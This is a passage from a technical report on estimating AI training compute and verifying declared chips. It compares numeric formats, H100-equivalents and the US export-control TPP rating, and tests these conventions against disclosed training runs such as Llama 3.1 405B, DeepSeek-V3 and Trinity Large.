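An inspector who calculates C from parameters and tokens should not adjust it for quality. The chips had to perform about 6 × N × D operations regardless of how much the model learned from them. If the inspector counted each FP4 operation as two-thirds of an operation, to reflect the factor of 1.5, the estimated chip-hours would be a third too low. A developer could then leave a third of its chips out of the declaration without raising suspicion.

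An estimate based on loss or test scores does need an adjustment. For each test, Epoch AI fits a curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute it knows, and then uses the curves to estimate another model's compute from its scores. If the known models trained in BF16, the result is the compute that a BF16 run would have needed. An FP4 run with the same scores would probably have used more operations, so the inspector should multiply the estimate by the compute factor before dividing by an FP4 speed.

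For example, suppose a model performs as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP in BF16, but the developer trained it in FP4 with a loss gap of 0.4%. The actual total would be between 1.08 × 10^26 and 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on the scaling law. FP4 also runs faster, by a factor of 1.59 in NVIDIA's test of Llama 3 8B. At that speed, the FP4 run would take 32% fewer chip-hours than a BF16 run with the same loss if it needed 1.08 times as much compute, about 5% fewer if it needed 1.5 times as much, and about 20% more if it needed 1.9 times as much. Developers would have little reason to train in FP4 if the highest figure were right, so the true penalty is probably towards the lower end.

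The inspector also needs to know whether the developer converted the model to fewer bits after training. Kumar and colleagues found that this conversion does more harm to models trained on more tokens per parameter. Beyond a certain point, a model trained for longer had a higher loss after conversion than one trained for less time. An inspector who tested only the converted versions could conclude that the longer run had used less compute. Inspectors should therefore ask for the model as it was at the end of training.

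## Putting different chips on one scale

In June 2025, the AI company xAI's Colossus data centre held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. To check whether these chips could have supplied the compute for a training run, an inspector has to convert them to one unit. Researchers mostly use the H100-equivalent, while the US government rates chips by total processing performance (TPP) for its export controls. The two units give matching results for Colossus and for most older chips, but not for some of the newest.

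### H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent expresses computing power as a number of H100s:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak / H100's peak)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak dense 8-bit performance, in either FP8 or INT8. Google's Ironwood chip has 2.3 times the H100's peak, so a million Ironwoods count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that major labs now widely use 8-bit formats for training and running models. Its estimates from 2024 used 16-bit peaks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports each system's 16-bit performance and its highest rate in any format. The highest rate can jump when a new chip adds a smaller format, even if the chip is no faster in the old ones.

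In Colossus, the H100s and H200s count as one each because they have the same arithmetic peaks. Each GB200 counts as 2.53, the ratio of its FP8 peak to the H100's (5,000 / 1,979 TFLOP/s). The total is about 276,000 H100-equivalents, and using 16-bit peaks gives the same total. Comparing the GB200's FP4 peak with the H100's FP8 peak would count each GB200 as 5.05 and give a total of 352,000, 27% more for the same machines.

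The check on declared chips can use H100-equivalents directly. If a BF16 run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,500 H100s for 90 days, any mixture of chips totaling 32,500 H100-equivalents could do it in the same time, provided every chip reaches the same share of its peak, which often doesn't happen. Epoch AI itself calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it relies on paper specifications.

### The US export-control rating

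The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, defines the rating as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion combined multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, and the 2 follows the datasheet convention of counting each step as two operations. The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication, so multiplying a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit activation counts as 8 bits. Under the full text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the exporter also uses the dense rate, adds up all the processing units on the chip, and takes whichever format gives the highest score.

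Because a datasheet's TFLOP/s figure already includes the 2, TPP is simply the dense peak in TFLOP/s times the number of bits. Someone who enters the datasheet figure as MacTOPS doubles the rating by mistake. For three NVIDIA chips the calculation gives:

- H100: 989 × 16 or 1,979 × 8, both about 15,800
- B200: 2,250 × 16, 4,500 × 8 or 9,000 × 4, all 36,000
- GB300: 2,500 × 16 or 5,000 × 8, both 40,000, but 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

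The GB300's TPP is therefore 60,000, since the highest score counts.

The strictest category of controls starts at a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. IFP describes the H100 and H200 as exceeding the thresholds by almost ten times, which is true only of the 1,600 figure. NVIDIA's H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under a lower threshold of 2,400.

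US rules changed several times in 2026, but TPP remained central to them. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption of denial for exports to China with case-by-case review, under certain conditions, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule refers to the existing definition of TPP and gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has the same arithmetic peaks as the MI300X, and its TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a 25% import tariff on chips that have a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and also meet a memory bandwidth condition.

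A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It restricts exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and adds licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chip factories also now have fewer ways to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls. The rule changes who needs a licence and what exporters must prove, but leaves the formula the same.

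An inspector can't calculate a chip's speed from its TPP without knowing which number format the TPP is based on. Dividing the GB300's TPP of 60,000 by 16 gives 3,750 TFLOP/s, but the chip's BF16 peak is 2,500 TFLOP/s.

### Does the choice of format matter?

Epoch AI argues that in most cases the choice of format doesn't affect the comparison, because a chip's peak usually scales inversely with the number of bits. If halving the bits always doubled the peak, a chip would have the same TPP in every format and would count as the same number of H100s whichever format or unit an inspector chose. The table tests this with the dense peaks given earlier, plus NVIDIA's INT8 rating of 624 trillion operations per second for the A100.

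| Chip | H100s by 16-bit peak | H100s by 8-bit peak | TPP | H100s by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 (INT8) | 5,000 | 0.32 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2,400 | 0.15 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| Google Ironwood | 2.3 | 2.3 | 36,900 | 2.3 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 2.5 | 40,300 | 2.5 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 54,000 | 3.4 |
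| NVIDIA GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 60,000 | 3.8 |
| AWS Trainium3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 20,100 | 1.3 |
| AMD MI455X | 5.1 | 10.2 | 161,000 | 10.2 |

Epoch AI's rule holds for the first six chips and fails for the last four. NVIDIA gave the B300 and GB300 extra FP4 speed, so they rate 50% higher by TPP than in an 8-bit comparison. Amazon and AMD gave the Trainium3 and MI455X extra 8-bit speed, so they count as about twice as many H100s at 8 bits as at 16, which moves the Trainium3 from less than one H100 to more than one.

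Only a few chip models are exceptions, but they are recent and common. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents and reports that the B300 alone accounts for most of the computing capacity NVIDIA now sells. Even if the B300's share were exactly half, rating NVIDIA's new chips by TPP instead of 8-bit peaks would raise their total by 25%.

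The choice of conversion ratio also matters when checking declared chips. The BF16 run that needs 32,500 H100s needs 12,900 GB300s at the same utilisation. An inspector who converted by TPP would expect only 8,600, so a developer could leave a third of its chips out of the declaration. The run needs 6,400 MI455Xs by the 16-bit ratio, but converting by either TPP or the 8-bit ratio gives 3,200.

NVIDIA's Rubin has two FP4 peaks, 35 PFLOP/s for training and 50 for inference, which give a TPP of 140,000 or 200,000, equivalent to 8.8 or 12.6 H100s. The export rule requires the highest rate the manufacturer claims, but only for dense matrices, so Rubin's TPP depends on whether the inference peak counts as a dense rate.

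### Chips that lack a format

The A100 fits the pattern in the table only because Epoch AI accepts INT8 in place of FP8. INT8 is useful for running models, but developers rarely train in it. In NVIDIA's tests, training on H100s was 1.30 to 1.53 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. If a developer trains in FP8 on H100s and in BF16 on A100s, one H100 would therefore be worth 4.1 to 4.9 A100s, assuming the two chips reach the same utilisation in BF16. That is between the BF16 ratio of 3.2 and the mixed-format ratio of 6.3.

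The even older V100 has no 8-bit tensor-core mode. Dividing its 16-bit peak of 125 TFLOP/s by the H100's 8-bit peak would make it count as 0.06 H100s, half the 0.13 obtained by comparing 16-bit peaks. TPP avoids this error by multiplying the V100's 125 by 16 bits to get 2,000, which is 0.13 of the H100's rating.

Comparing Huawei's Ascend 910C with the H200 at 8 bits can be misleading for training, because the 910C's 8-bit format is INT8, whereas the H200 also has FP8. IFP puts the H200's processing power about 32% above the 910C's, and considers the comparison fairly straightforward because 8 bits is the smallest format on both chips. But in the same report, IFP treats INT4 on Google's TPUs as useful for inference but not for training, and the same reasoning applies to INT8 on Huawei's chips. If FP8 speeds up training on the H200 as much as it does on the H100, an H200 would be worth about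 1.7 to 2 of the Huawei chips in an FP8 run, before accounting for differences in software or reliability.

Chips without FP4 are harder to rate, because peak figures exaggerate what FP4 adds. Comparing the GB300's FP4 peak with the H100's FP8 peak makes one GB300 worth 7.6 H100s, while TPP gives 3.8. In NVIDIA's June 2026 benchmarks for Llama 3.1 405B, a GB300 in NVFP4 ran at 3,575 TFLOP/s and an H100 in FP8 at 822, a ratio of 4.3. TPP comes much closer to this measured ratio because it gives an FP4 operation half the weight of an FP8 one. The match is partly a coincidence, since the weight is based on the number of bits, not on measured training speed. Nemotron 3 Super gained only 4% from FP4 on the same chip, so for that model TPP would greatly overstate the benefit of the GB300's FP4 hardware.

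### The American lead over China

The choice of unit greatly affects one of the best-known estimates in the debate over chip exports. IFP estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. The lower figure is based on the FP8 performance of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and the higher one on their FP4 performance, with the same number of chips in both.

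IFP's footnotes contain enough detail to reconstruct the range. NVIDIA makes 63% of US production, and IFP assumes that all of it supports FP4. It also counts another 7% as capable of 4-bit arithmetic, which is about half of Google's TPUs. A B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. If the NVIDIA share triples, the TPU share doubles and the remaining 30% does not change, the US total grows by:

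0.63 × 3 + 0.07 × 2 + 0.30 = 2.33

Multiplying 21 by 2.33 gives 49. China's total stays the same, because in this scenario it has almost no chips that can multiply in 4 bits.

An earlier IFP report, which used TPP, put the lead at 31 times. Under TPP, the B300's extra FP4 speed counts for a factor of 1.5 instead of 3. Applying that to the NVIDIA share turns 21 into about 28, so the earlier figure fits reasonably well with the new range. However, IFP warns in an appendix that TPP can mislead in comparisons of Blackwell with the older Hopper chips, because many workloads can't swap FP8 operations for FP4 ones.

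For training, the evidence favours the lower part of the range. When IFP published the report in December 2025, it knew of no frontier company that trained large models in FP4 and took advantage of Blackwell's extra speed. NVIDIA has since done so with Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra, but in its GB300 benchmarks FP4 training was only 1.04 to 1.56 times as fast as 8-bit training for most models. If every NVIDIA chip in the estimate trained in FP4 with gains of that size, the lead would be 22 to 28 times. NVIDIA reports that FP4 was 1.73 times as fast in one test with other software, but even that gain would raise the lead to only about 31 times.

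The format also affects how attractive the H200 looks as an export. IFP estimates that an H200 cluster provides 70% as much training performance per dollar as a B300 cluster if both use FP8, but only 20% if the B300s can use FP4. With unrestricted H200 exports, it expects the American lead to shrink to 1.3–4.0 times in FP8, or 2.1–6.7 times in FP4. In one passage IFP links the 1.3–4.0 range to heavy use of FP4, but this must be a mistake, since FP4 favours the side with more Blackwells. In either format, unrestricted exports would cut the lead at least fivefold, so IFP's main argument does not depend on which format is used.

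These are forecasts for one year's production under a hypothetical policy. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The figure for China includes chips it makes itself.

### Memory and links between chips

H100-equivalents and TPP both measure only a chip's arithmetic speed, so the H200 and H100 score the same. But the H200 has 40% more memory bandwidth and almost twice as much memory, and NVIDIA reports it can run language models up to twice as fast.

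Memory matters so much because a model generates its answers one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, along with stored values for the earlier text. One read of the weights can serve several users, but only those who need a token at that moment. As a result, the tensor cores are idle much of the time. Large models also have to be split across many chips, which need fast links to exchange data for every token.

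Li's *Inference Performance Index* (November 2026) introduced a measure for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index covers AI agents, which accumulate a lot of stored text as they work through long, multi-step tasks. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 equals about 25 H100s on this measure, ten times as many as by 8-bit peak. The index also rates a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack at 1.9 times a B300 in a group of eight. The GB300's arithmetic peak is only 11% higher, so most of that difference comes from the links between chips. Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) reports that total capacity grew 4.6 times on the index but only 2.6 times by 8-bit peak.

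Measured differences can be even larger. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which each GB300 served 57.5 coding agents at once and each H200 served 1.4, so the GB300 served about 41 times as many. But the advantage depends heavily on the workload. IFP cites NVIDIA tests on a dense 70-billion-parameter model and a small mixture-of-experts model, in which Blackwell chips were only four to five times as fast as the H200. So no single number can convert H100s into GB300s for inference, although 2.5 is clearly too low for agents.

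Training depends much less on memory bandwidth. The developer has all the text in advance and can process it in large batches, so the chip uses each weight it reads for many thousands of tokens. IFP describes training as typically limited by arithmetic. Experts told IFP that most training does not need large groups of tightly linked chips, though the largest clusters, with well over 100,000 chips, may lose some speed without them.

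In NVIDIA's June 2026 benchmark results for Llama 3.1 405B in FP8, a GB300 was worth 3.2 H100s, while the ratio of their peak arithmetic rates is 2.5. Better memory and links, newer software, or a difference in cluster size may explain some of the extra 27%. This error is much smaller than the factor of ten for agents.

The move from the GB300 to Rubin shows the same contrast. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that throughput per watt rose more than tenfold for agents. In training, NVIDIA (2026) reports that Rubin was only 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU across seven MLPerf benchmarks, less than the 2.3 times implied by the chips' FP4 training peaks. DeepSeek-V3 sped up the most. On 1,024 GPUs, its training test took 4.14 minutes with Rubin and 8.03 with the GB300. The two dense Llama models trained 1.5 and 1.6 times as fast. DeepSeek-V3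 needs much more communication between chips, so Rubin's faster links may have helped, but the results don't separate the effect of the links from that of faster arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning could be an exception, because the model generates many attempts at each task before it learns from them. Yet the reinforcement-learning benchmark in NVIDIA's results showed only a 1.4-times improvement, one of the two smallest. That test used 64 GPUs and may not resemble training with long-running agents. If generation used most of a run's chip-hours, an inspector would need a separate conversion for generation.

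DeepSeek-V3's training run on H800s provides evidence of how much slower links matter. The original US controls of October 2022 set a threshold for the speed of a chip's links as well as its arithmetic, and NVIDIA designed the H800 with slower links to stay below it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) then replaced those criteria with simpler ones based on TPP, which is the same for the H800 and the H100. Despite the slower links, DeepSeek-V3's H800s, with the help of FP8, matched the delivered rate of Llama 3.1 405B's H100s while setting aside part of each chip for communication. The slower links did reduce performance, but careful engineering kept the loss far smaller than the gaps that the Inference Performance Index finds between chips.

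## Finding out which format a training run used

If an inspector doesn't know whether a developer trained on H100s in BF16 or FP8, the estimated number of chips for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP could range from 21,200 to 32,500, based on NVIDIA's measured speed-ups. Outsiders can look for the format in technical reports, code, configuration files and released weights. But much of this evidence shows the format the developer used to store the model rather than the one the chips used for multiplication during training.

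### What technical reports disclose

The best public evidence is a report that lists which operations ran in each format. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA pretrained on 20 trillion tokens with DeepSeek's FP8 recipe. The recipe used E4M3 for every tensor, but NVIDIA kept the first and last four linear layers in BF16. *Nemotron-H* (2025) gives similar detail for a 56-billion-parameter model.

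Other statements are less precise. *Every Activation Boosted* says the Ling 2.0 models were trained "entirely in FP8 precision". The paper cites DeepSeek's approach, which keeps some operations in BF16 or FP32, so "entirely" probably means throughout the run rather than in every operation.

"FP8" can also mean several things. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about training models after pretraining, warns that the format can be used for weights converted on loading, for generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, for the stored values for earlier text, or for the matrix multiplications themselves. Only FP8 multiplication in the forward and backward passes gives the training speed-ups described earlier. In the book's FP8 test of a 14-billion-parameter model, the software converted the weights to FP8 once and expanded them again for each multiplication, which saved memory but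 did not gain the speed of FP8 arithmetic.

A report may also describe a simulated run, as *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* does, which gains no speed from the smaller format.

Some developers build the format into their operation counts. In one chart, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) counts each FP8 operation as half a BF16 operation and each FP4 operation as a quarter. The chart is about running the model, but a developer could count training compute the same way. The total for an FP8 run would then be half the real number of operations. An inspector who divided that total by an FP8 speed would be counting FP8's speed advantage twice.

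### DeepSeek-V4: FP4 weights, FP8 multiplication

On the DeepSeek-V4 model card, DeepSeek labels the base models "FP8 Mixed" and the chat models "FP4 + FP8 Mixed". The chat models store their experts in FP4 and most other weights in FP8. Someone who saw only the chat models might conclude that DeepSeek trained them in FP4. If the chips were GB200s, using their FP4 peak instead of their FP8 peak would halve the estimated number of chips.

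*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek introduced FP4 only after pretraining, through quantisation-aware training. At each step, the software rounds the experts' FP32 master weights to MXFP4, converts the result to FP8 and multiplies in FP8. The backward pass uses the same FP8 weights, and the updates go to the FP32 master weights.

Converting weights from FP4 to FP8 usually loses no information. Each of DeepSeek's FP8 blocks has 128 × 128 weights and covers 512 MXFP4 blocks, each with its own scale. E4M3 has two more exponent bits than FP4, so it can represent the differences between those scales if the largest is no more than 2^14 (about 16,000) times the smallest, a limit that follows from the definitions of the two formats. DeepSeek checked that its weights were within this limit.

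The software uses the FP4 weights directly when the model generates attempts for reinforcement learning. But *DeepSeek-V4* notes that current chips have the same peak rate for multiplying FP4 by FP8 as for multiplying FP8 by FP8, so the main gain is in memory.

The format of DeepSeek-V4's pretraining is less certain. The report gives pretraining settings such as the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and sequence length, but not the number format. However, DeepSeek built its training software on the system it used for DeepSeek-V3, and the report describes reusing an "existing FP8 training framework" for the later FP4 stage. The base models are also stored in mixed FP8. DeepSeek therefore very likely pretrained them in FP8, but this is an inference.

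The training settings for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek pretrained on 45 trillion tokens, don't specify a format either. The report describes storing values for earlier text in FP4, but the software expands these values before using them, so FP4 saves storage without speeding up multiplication. An inspector who searched the report for "FP4" would find this feature and could easily mistake it for the format of the training run.

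### Other models whose weights mislead

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with the expert weights, which make up more than 90% of the parameters, in MXFP4. The smaller format lets the 120-billion-parameter version fit on a single 80 GB GPU. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says OpenAI introduced the format in post-training.

The same card reports 2.1 million H100-hours for training the larger model. The H100 has no FP4 mode, so FP4 can't have sped up the run's arithmetic. The card's description of pretraining doesn't give the number format, so it could have been BF16 or FP8.

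Developers can also release weights in a wider format than they used for training, as NVIDIA did when it released Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model in BF16. They could do the same with a model trained in FP8. In *Nemotron-H*, NVIDIA tested its FP8-trained models in both FP8 and BF16 and got similar results, so releasing such a model in BF16 need not make it noticeably worse.

Those tests also show that performance is a poor clue to the training format, because models usually scored slightly higher in BF16 than in the format they were trained in. The 56-billion-parameter model was an exception, and eventually did better in FP8.

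Sometimes the company that chose the stored format didn't train the model. NVIDIA converted a later version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to NVFP4 and released it under NVIDIA's name. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the NVFP4 version scored 88.42% and the FP8 version scored 88.51%.

| Released model | Format of the weights | Format of the training multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 base | Mixed FP8 | Very likely FP8 |
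| DeepSeek-V4 chat | FP4 experts, most others FP8 | FP8 in post-training, very likely FP8 before |
| gpt-oss-120b | MXFP4 experts | Undisclosed, but not native FP4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra base | BF16 | Mostly NVFP4, with some MXFP8 and BF16 |

### Configuration files and training code

Software uses a model's configuration file to load the weights, but the file may not fully describe even the format they are stored in. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek-V4's file lists FP8 as the quantisation method, and the model card lists 8-bit floating-point and 8-bit integer tensors but no 4-bit type. The integers are probably FP4 values packed two to a byte. Only a later version of the file lists FP4 as the experts' format.

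vLLM, an open-source program for running models, assumes FP4 experts in DeepSeek-V4 when that line is missing, so that older files still work. An inspector who read the older file without knowing this default would see only FP8.

Published training code can be just as misleading, because it may not be the code that trained the model. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* is a recipe for pretraining the DeepSeek-V4-Flash design in MXFP8 on GB200s. NVIDIA tested it for 100 steps in August 2026, after DeepSeek had trained its own model, so the recipe isn't evidence of which format DeepSeek used.

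The page does list the details an inspector should ask for: the exact command, the chips, the format and the speed in tokens per second. A developer could provide the same for its own run, along with logs that show any changes of format.

### What the chips can rule out

A list of the chips used can rule out some formats, but it can't show which one the developer chose. A run on A100s gains no speed from FP8, even if its report says it used FP8, and a run on H100s gains no speed from FP4. On Blackwell chips, BF16, FP8 and FP4 are all possible, and Reflection chose BF16 for Beam.

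A model's weight format doesn't show which chips were used either. NVIDIA tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has FP4 experts, on H100s and H200s. These chips can store 4-bit values but can't multiply them natively.

A run's speed could reveal its format in extreme cases. If an H100 averaged more than 989 TFLOP/s over a dense training run, at least some of the multiplication must have been in a smaller format than BF16. Real runs are much slower, and the delivered rates of Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 and DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 were too close to show which format each used.

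### Whether weights carry traces of training

There appears to be no published research on whether a model's weights alone reveal which format its training run used for multiplication. The closest work looks at format conversions done after training.

In *ZipNN*, Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) studied how far software can compress model files without losing information. In most models, the mantissa bits look almost random and barely compress. But in some models, which they call "clean", rounding the weights or converting them between formats after training has set many bits to zero. An ordinary FP32 model shrinks to about 83% of its original size, while XLM-RoBERTa, a clean language model, shrinks to 42%.

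An inspector could look for similar patterns in the weights. If the last 16 bits of every FP32 weight are zero, the file holds BF16 values stored as FP32. If each block of 32 BF16 weights has at most 15 distinct values, spaced like the FP4 values, someone probably converted them from MXFP4. But these patterns would look the same whether the developer had trained the model in the lower-precision format or converted it afterwards.

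Low-precision training usually leaves no such pattern, because the updates go to the FP32 master weights and not to the rounded copies. Suppose a master weight is 1.0413. With a scale of 1, its E4M3 copy during training is 1. If the developer releases the model in BF16, the stored value is about 1.039, which is rounded from the master weight and not from the E4M3 copy. A model trained in BF16 would also have weights on the BF16 grid.

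NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 run kept the working weights in E4M3 so that chips could exchange them faster, but it still kept the master weights in FP32. NVIDIA could therefore have saved the same model in either format.

FP8 training might still leave subtle statistical traces, because rounding affects the gradients and therefore the weight updates. To detect them, researchers would probably need pairs of models that differed only in training format. Any trace in the smallest bits would also be easy to remove. Hershcovitch and colleagues found that clean models quickly lose their extra zeros with further training. *Bit-wise Training of Neural Network Weights* (2022) reports that six low-order bits of each weight could take any value after training with little effect on accuracy. That result came from small image-recognition networks with 32-bit weights, though, and a BF16 file has far fewer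 spare bits.

A model's outputs can reveal the format in which a company runs it. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running gpt-oss-120b. The BF16 services averaged 99.7 on a similarity scale, while six FP8 or "Turbo" services averaged 92.1. But this method needs a reference copy of the same model running in a known format, and an inspector rarely has a second copy of a model trained in another format. The BF16 services were presumably running weights expanded from OpenAI's MXFP4 release, so even the reference wasn't in the released format.

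### Epoch AI's survey

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) shows how often public documents reveal the training format. Epoch AI used software to search technical reports and code for terms such as "fp16" and "mixed_precision". It then used GPT-4.1, a language model, to identify the most likely format from the surrounding text and cite the evidence.

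The survey identified a format for 272 of 837 (about a third) notable AI models released between 2008 and 2025. In a larger set of more than 1,500 models, it identified a format for 570 and found similar trends.

Epoch AI checked 194 cases by hand and found 8 errors (4%). That is good for an automated search, but the errors occurred mostly where the format had to be inferred from clues such as the available hardware or a software library's default settings. An inspector faces the same problem with any developer that doesn't state the format. The error rate also doesn't cover the models for which the survey found no format.

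Developers have published few details about many of the best-known recent models. In its survey, Epoch AI found that early adopters of new formats were often in the top tenth for compute in their year. If the undisclosed models are similar, the survey probably makes new formats appear to spread later than they did.

In the survey, FP16 and BF16 each reached about half of models by around the third year and became the default within five years. Based on that pattern, Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that FP8 could become standard by around 2028 and that 4-bit training might follow.

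### How practice compares in 2026

Large developers seem to have moved to 8-bit training faster than the projection. Epoch AI now compares chips at 8 bits, partly because it understands that major labs widely train in 8-bit formats. This is consistent with the survey, which covered notable models from all kinds of developers. But Epoch AI doesn't present this as a new count, and few leading labs publish enough detail to confirm it.

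Developers are using three generations of training formats at once, BF16, FP8 and FP4. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Behemoth and Ling-1T all used FP8, and NVIDIA has moved to FP4 for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Beam used BF16, and Apertus returned to it after FP8 training became unstable.

That makes guessing a format from the year risky. When Epoch AI estimated the compute for OpenAI's iGPT-L, it assumed FP16 because a large company had trained the model in 2020. A similar guess about a 2026 run on GB200s could be wrong in either direction. Given the earlier estimates of 12,900 chips in BF16 and 8,100 in FP4, an inspector who wrongly assumed FP4 could miss 4,800 undeclared chips, and one who wrongly assumed BF16 could accuse an honest developer of hiding that many.

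## Testing the conventions against runs with known chip-hours

An inspector who knows a run's format still has to choose a chip speed to divide its training compute by. A few developers have disclosed both the training compute and the chip-hours of a run, so the inspector can test that choice by predicting the chip-hours from the compute and comparing the prediction with the disclosed figure.

### Five predictions for two runs

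The test covers five conventions for a chip's speed:

- Headline peak: 40% of the highest floating-point rate the vendor advertises.
- 16-bit peak: 40% of the chip's dense BF16 or FP16 peak.
- Format peak: 40% of the dense peak for the format the run used.
- TPP: 40% of the H100's dense BF16 peak, multiplied by the ratio of the chip's TPP to the H100's.
- Measured rate: the delivered rate of another run on the same kind of chip in the same format.

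Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 trained at almost the same delivered rate, 342 and 343 TFLOP/s per chip, on chips with the same peak in each format. But Meta used BF16 and DeepSeek mostly used FP8, which has twice the peak.

| Convention | Llama 3.1 405B (million chip-hours) | DeepSeek-V3 (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Headline peak | 6.7 | 0.58 |
| 16-bit peak | 26.7 | 2.31 |
| Format peak | 26.7 | 1.15 |
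| TPP | 26.7 | 2.31 |
| Measured rate | 31.6 | 2.34 |
| **Actual** | 30.8 | 2.66 |

The measured rates come from other runs. For Llama, the table uses the BF16 rate of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, about 334 TFLOP/s per chip, estimated from its FP8 speed and its 26% gain from FP8. For DeepSeek-V3, it uses the 390 TFLOP/s that Meta reported for Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8. The close match for Llama is partly luck, because Apertus is a much smaller model and its rate excludes interruptions.

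### Runs on Blackwell chips and TPUs

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion active parameters, which the American start-up Arcee AI pretrained on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 B300s. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that pretraining took 33 days, and The Decoder gives the same figure. The run therefore used 1.62 million chip-hours for 1.33 × 10^24 FLOP, or 227 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 10% of the B300's dense BF16 peak.

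The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes a model with 12 billion active parameters. Upstage pretrained it on 19.7 trillion tokens with 480 B200s, in a mixture of FP8 and BF16. The report gives a speed of 7,200 tokens per second but not the total hours. This must be the speed per chip, because the run would have taken 87 years if the whole cluster ran at that speed. By the simple rule, it equals 518 TFLOP/s per chip. At that speed, pretraining would take 66 days, which fits Upstage's plan to finish within three months.

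Reflection's Beam is a third Blackwell run, and it averaged 287 TFLOP/s per chip over all its chip-hours. Google's PaLM is an older example that used TPUs. Chowdhery and colleagues trained its 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens, using 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 for another 336. The run took 8.4 million chip-hours and averaged 84 TFLOP/s per chip, or 30% of the chip's BF16 peak of 275 TFLOP/s.

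The conventions are harder to test on Huawei's Ascend chips, because the two conflicting peaks for the 910C would give predictions that differ by a factor of 2.3 for any run. For AMD's chips, the best evidence in this report is a benchmark ratio, discussed below.

The next table shows the predicted chip-hours divided by the actual ones. A value of 0.25 means the convention predicts a quarter of the hours the run took.

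| Run | Chip | Headline peak | 16-bit peak | Format peak | TPP | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Solar Open | B200 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Beam | B300 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1.26 |
| Trinity Large | B300 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| PaLM | TPU v4 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | – |

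The headline peak for the B200 and B300 is 18,000 TFLOP/s, in FP4 with sparsity. The format column treats Solar Open as an FP8 run and assumes that Arcee trained Trinity in BF16. In the last column, the prediction for Beam is based on Trinity, and the prediction for Trinity is based on Beam. The prediction for Solar Open is based on NVIDIA's 2025 benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 on GB200s, which reached 606 TFLOP/s.

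### What 40% has to do with it

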